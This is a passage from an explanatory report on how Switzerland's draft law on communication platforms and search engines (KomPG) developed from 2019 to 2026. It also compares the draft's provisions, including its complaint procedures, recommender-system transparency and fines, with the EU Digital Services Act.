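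## From the report to a draft Swiss platform law

The Swiss government is still drafting the law that will determine whether the publisher in Chur can challenge her ranking. The process began with the BAKOM project group's paper of 16 August 2019, which combined Dreyer and Schulz's analysis with other people's proposals.

Dreyer and Schulz supplied most of the description of intermediaries and their effects. BAKOM took the demand for action from Otfried Jarren, a Zurich communication scholar who chaired EMEK at the time. Jarren had argued in a 2018 article that intermediaries lacked generally accepted rules and a sufficient legal basis, that a liberal democracy needs both, and that politicians should deliberately shape the change under way. The project group quoted him repeatedly in its conclusion and adopted his call to clarify the legal position of intermediaries.

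The project group took its method for choosing measures from a scheme for governing algorithms that Florian Saurwein, Natascha Just and Michael Latzer published in 2015. In the group's version, the government would first list the theoretical dangers, then test selected ones against evidence, and then decide on each problem separately. It could do nothing, rely on co-regulation or, only as a last step, turn to state regulation. The 2015 scheme distinguishes more options, including self-regulation by companies and industries, which the group left out.

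This order puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a law. The government would not regulate filter bubbles, because the evidence for them is too weak. If researchers found that unlabelled election advertising was common, companies could first agree on a labelling code under BAKOM's supervision, and parliament would legislate only if that failed. Co-regulation is the weak point because it needs an industry willing to write rules, and the largest intermediaries had their headquarters abroad.

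The group saw no need for new AI rules in the mass media. For intermediaries, it wanted a closer examination and a specifically Swiss approach, but not necessarily a law.

The group showed this restraint partly because it did not believe that false reports on social media immediately change how people vote. It thought that distrust of elites, dissatisfaction with politics and economic inequality probably mattered more. The state also already had one remedy. In a January 2011 ruling, the Federal Supreme Court had accepted that authorities may correct obviously false or misleading information before a vote, and may even have to.

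Still, the group went further than the Federal Council, which had decided in 2017 to wait. It asked for a governance report by spring 2021 that would examine measures and, where appropriate, propose some. This deadline contributed more to the later law than any of the group's findings, because someone now had to report back to the government.

### From the working group to a decision to legislate

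The interdepartmental working group delivered its own report to the Federal Council in December 2019. The report covered many subjects besides media, and the group considered existing law broadly suitable for AI. The Federal Council instructed BAKOM to write the governance report with the Federal Chancellery.

BAKOM first commissioned more research. Its list for 2020 has six studies, including Schulz and Dreyer's second report. The other five cover existing Swiss rules and options for new ones, the opportunities and dangers of intermediaries for the Swiss public, changes in the public sphere from the viewpoint of fundamental rights, the constitutional principles for regulating online debate, and what makes a public sphere work in a democracy. In spring 2020, BAKOM also invited researchers to propose projects on disinformation and hate speech. Its interest in harmful content, as distinct from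 ranking, therefore predates the governance report.

BAKOM completed that report on 17 November 2021, about half a year late. It credited platforms with making it easier for people to speak publicly, particularly those whom journalists ignore, and with increasing the variety of visible opinions. But it also found that hate speech had increased in Switzerland. For example, the federal police had recorded more hate speech against members of the government and parliament during the pandemic.

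BAKOM also found that platforms could delete too much and too little at the same time. An automatic filter may remove lawful posts, while a company's own rules allow posts that are illegal in Switzerland. Nobody could measure either problem properly, because the companies published no figures on deletions or blocked accounts in Switzerland, and most gave researchers little access to data.

The report also covered how journalism is funded. Swiss newspapers' advertising revenue had fallen by about 75 per cent, from 1.76 billion francs in 2007 to 432 million in 2020. BAKOM linked the decline to competition from platforms and feared that the quality of the news would suffer. The report still discussed ranking, in a section on how algorithmic selection distorts public communication through the data it uses, the way it reacts to users and the way it sorts content.

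BAKOM's most useful contribution was to point out that platforms already had rules, so the question was who should write them, who should be consulted and who should enforce them. Its summary ends with a call for a broad debate, which is less than the project group had asked for. The Federal Council then told BAKOM's parent department to present a paper by the end of 2022 on whether and how to regulate platforms. On 5 April 2023, the Council decided that Switzerland needed to act and ordered a draft law.

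One alternative to a Swiss law was to rely on the European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since 17 February 2024. The act binds the same companies, and they might have extended its benefits to Swiss users voluntarily. The consultancy Ecoplan examined this possibility in a 2024 impact assessment for the bill. Some platforms had given Swiss researchers access to data or opened their advertising archives, but Ecoplan expected companies to apply European rules in Switzerland only where leaving the country out would cost more than including it. It concluded that Swiss users were worse off than users in the EU.

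### What the draft would require

The Federal Council published the draft Federal Act on Communication Platforms and Search Engines (KomPG) on 29 October 2025. BAKOM's explanatory report, *Vorentwurf des Bundesgesetzes über Kommunikationsplattformen und Suchmaschinen (VE-KomPG)* (2025), gives the reasons for each article.

The draft covers only platforms and search engines that at least 10 per cent of the resident population, currently around 900,000 people, use per month, averaged over six months. It applies regardless of where the company is based.

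The platform's main purpose must be to spread users' content publicly for opinion, entertainment or education. Facebook, X and YouTube fit this description, and open channels on Telegram or WhatsApp can too. Private chats, online shops and newspaper comment sections do not. Wikipedia falls outside the law because it has no commercial purpose.

The draft regulates procedure. It creates no new offences and gives no authority the power to order a post removed. Suppose a woman in Bern finds a comment on a large platform that she considers criminal incitement to hatred. She can report it, anonymously if she likes, with a link and her reasons. The company must decide promptly, though the draft sets no fixed deadline. If it blocks the comment, it must tell the writer and explain why. If it leaves the comment up, it must explain its decision to the woman, provided she has left contact details.

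Whichever of them loses has at least six months to complain to the company. Software may prepare the decision on the complaint, but a qualified person must check it. Either can also go directly to an independent dispute body, which normally has 90 days to resolve the case, or 180 if it is complex. The company pays for the procedure even if it wins, apart from a small fee that the body may charge the user. The result is not binding, and BAKOM relies on public pressure to make companies follow it. That may work for a well-known politician's post, but one comment in Bern seems unlikely to draw much public pressure. Both sides can still go to court.

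BAKOM acknowledged that a reporting system like this may encourage overblocking. The draft therefore requires companies to decide carefully and bars them from systematically blocking every reported post and waiting for complaints. As long as the writer can still complain, the company should block a post rather than delete it. BAKOM would step in only against systematic violations, so it would not become a complaints office for individual posts.

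The rules on recommender systems come closest to the subject of the 2019 report. Companies would have to disclose the main parameters of their recommendations and offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling. In the invented news feed described earlier, the operator would probably have to disclose that predicted comments and "likes" determine the order. It is less clear whether it would also have to disclose that a comment counts five times as much. A user who chose a feed without profiling might see the newspaper article again, but the 2023 experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram gives little reason to expect a large change in political attitudes.

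Companies would also have to label advertising, publish the main criteria they use to target it and keep a public archive of advertisements. These rules would make dark ads much harder to hide. Research institutions and civil society organisations would gain a right to access data.

Every year, companies would assess the risks their services pose to Swiss society, including risks to fundamental rights, public opinion and votes. An outside firm would check each year whether they had met their obligations. BAKOM could fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

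These provisions give the publisher in Chur little remedy. The duties to explain restrictions and hear complaints apply to platforms but not to search engines. A platform must notify the author of a restricted post only if it thinks the post is illegal or breaks its terms of use. BAKOM expressly excludes cases where a recommender system merely rearranges content to suit a user's preferences. The publisher could read about the main parameters, and researchers could request data on her behalf, but she could not demand a decision about her own site.

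### The consultation and the revised plan

The consultation ended on 16 February 2026. *Bundesrat will mehr Jugendschutz in geplanter Plattformregulierung* (2023), an article in the Swiss IT magazine Netzwoche that was updated in October 2026, reports that 136 respondents, or 67 per cent of those who gave an opinion, wholly or mostly supported the draft, while 53 opposed it and 13 were neutral. Twenty-two of the 26 cantons were in favour, while Thurgau rejected the draft entirely and Schwyz mostly did.

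Google and Meta rejected the draft law, Microsoft leaned towards rejection, and TikTok gave no overall verdict. Three parties also opposed it: the right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP), the liberal FDP and the small Christian conservative EDU. Together they won 92 of the 200 seats in the National Council in 2023. If they stay united, the bill will need almost all the other votes to pass.

Critics object that regulation of this kind threatens free speech. In 2025, Andreas Gafner, an EDU member of parliament, urged the government to take American criticism of the EU on this point seriously. BAKOM answers that the draft contains no rules on specific content beyond what is already illegal, and that threats and insults also silence people. This is a good response to the charge of state censorship, but it does less to address the risk that cautious companies will remove legal posts.

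Other critics wanted the draft to cover more kinds of content. Its reporting procedure applied only to a fixed list of offences connected with hate speech, while the European one covers all illegal content. BAKOM had argued that hate speech has a particularly direct effect on free expression, and that illegal pornography and copyright violations are not specific to very large platforms. This is true, but it does little to help users who find such material on those platforms. After the consultation, the Federal Council decided instead that users should be able to report anything they believe to be illegal. The wider procedure will help more victims, but it will also require companies to make more difficult legal judgements, which may increase overblocking.

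The draft also required companies to assess risks but not to reduce them. A parliamentary motion by Regina Durrer had already demanded that they do both, and BAKOM conceded that its draft met the motion only in part. The Federal Council has now accepted a duty to reduce risks to minors. Very large services will have to analyse how they create or increase these risks, and then take measures against them. For public opinion and votes, the October 2025 draft requires only the assessment.

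As a third change, the Federal Council now wants the law to cover AI search engines expressly. BAKOM had defined a search engine as a service that lets users search the internet on any subject and displays various results, so it was doubtful whether a chatbot that writes a single answer qualified. *Plattformregulierung* (2026), an article published in the business magazine Bilanz a week after the announcement, still found the plan too lenient.

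As of December 2026, the KomPG is still a draft. The Federal Council took note of the results on 14 October and, according to BAKOM, will send parliament a bill by the end of June 2027. Parliament can then amend or reject it. If it passes, opponents can force a popular vote by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days.

### How much came from Dreyer and Schulz?

The 2019 report's influence on the project group is well documented, because the group cited it by page. There is much less evidence of its influence after that. The summary of BAKOM's 2021 report names none of the authors whose studies it draws on. The general part of the 2025 explanatory report names Ecoplan's assessment, BAKOM's 2021 report and Council of Europe recommendations, but not Dreyer and Schulz.

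Dreyer and Schulz's report is still indirectly connected to the draft law. It informed the project group, the group asked for a governance report, and the governance report led to the 2023 decision. But each step also had other causes. Jarren had called for rules, members of parliament kept submitting motions, and the European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020. The group of advisers had also grown. According to the Digital Society Initiative's *DSI submits consultation response on new platform legislation*, the University of Zurich team that commented on the draft included computer scientists, ethicists and political scientists as well as lawyers and communication scholars.

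For the individual clauses, the European act is much the likelier model. BAKOM itself wrote that the draft follows it closely so that companies face similar duties in both places. In Lenz & Staehelin's *Draft Bill on Communication Platforms and Search Engines in Switzerland*, the law firm also describes the bill as inspired by the European act but narrower. The details confirm this:

| Subject | Swiss draft of October 2025 | Digital Services Act |
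|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Platforms and search engines with 10% of the population as monthly users | Intermediary services of all sizes, with the strictest duties from 45 million users, about 10% of the EU population |
| Reports by users | Listed offences connected with hate speech | All illegal content |
| Time to complain to the company | At least six months | At least six months |
| Out-of-court decision | 90 days, or 180 in complex cases | 90 days, or 180 in complex cases |
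| Recommender systems | Main parameters and one option without profiling | Main parameters and, on very large services, one option without profiling |
| Risks to society | Yearly assessment | Yearly assessment and a duty to reduce risks |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 6% of worldwide turnover |

Two groups of lawyers working independently could easily both propose a complaints procedure, but they are very unlikely to choose the same six months, 90 and 180 days, and 6 per cent.

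The draft's reasoning resembles that of the 2019 report in places. BAKOM justified covering only the largest services on the grounds that their reach gives them influence on public opinion, and Dreyer and Schulz had argued that an intermediary's potential influence grows with its audience. But this argument is common, and the European act also treats the largest services most strictly. The duty to publish the main parameters resembles the declaration that Schulz and Dankert proposed in 2016, but it also has a direct European counterpart.

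The Swiss draft leaves out the in-house officer whom Schulz and Dankert had proposed, which is the clearest evidence that it was not based directly on the Hamburg proposals. BAKOM's list of duties in the draft includes a contact point, a legal representative and a yearly outside evaluation, but no such officer. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires very large services to have an independent compliance department.
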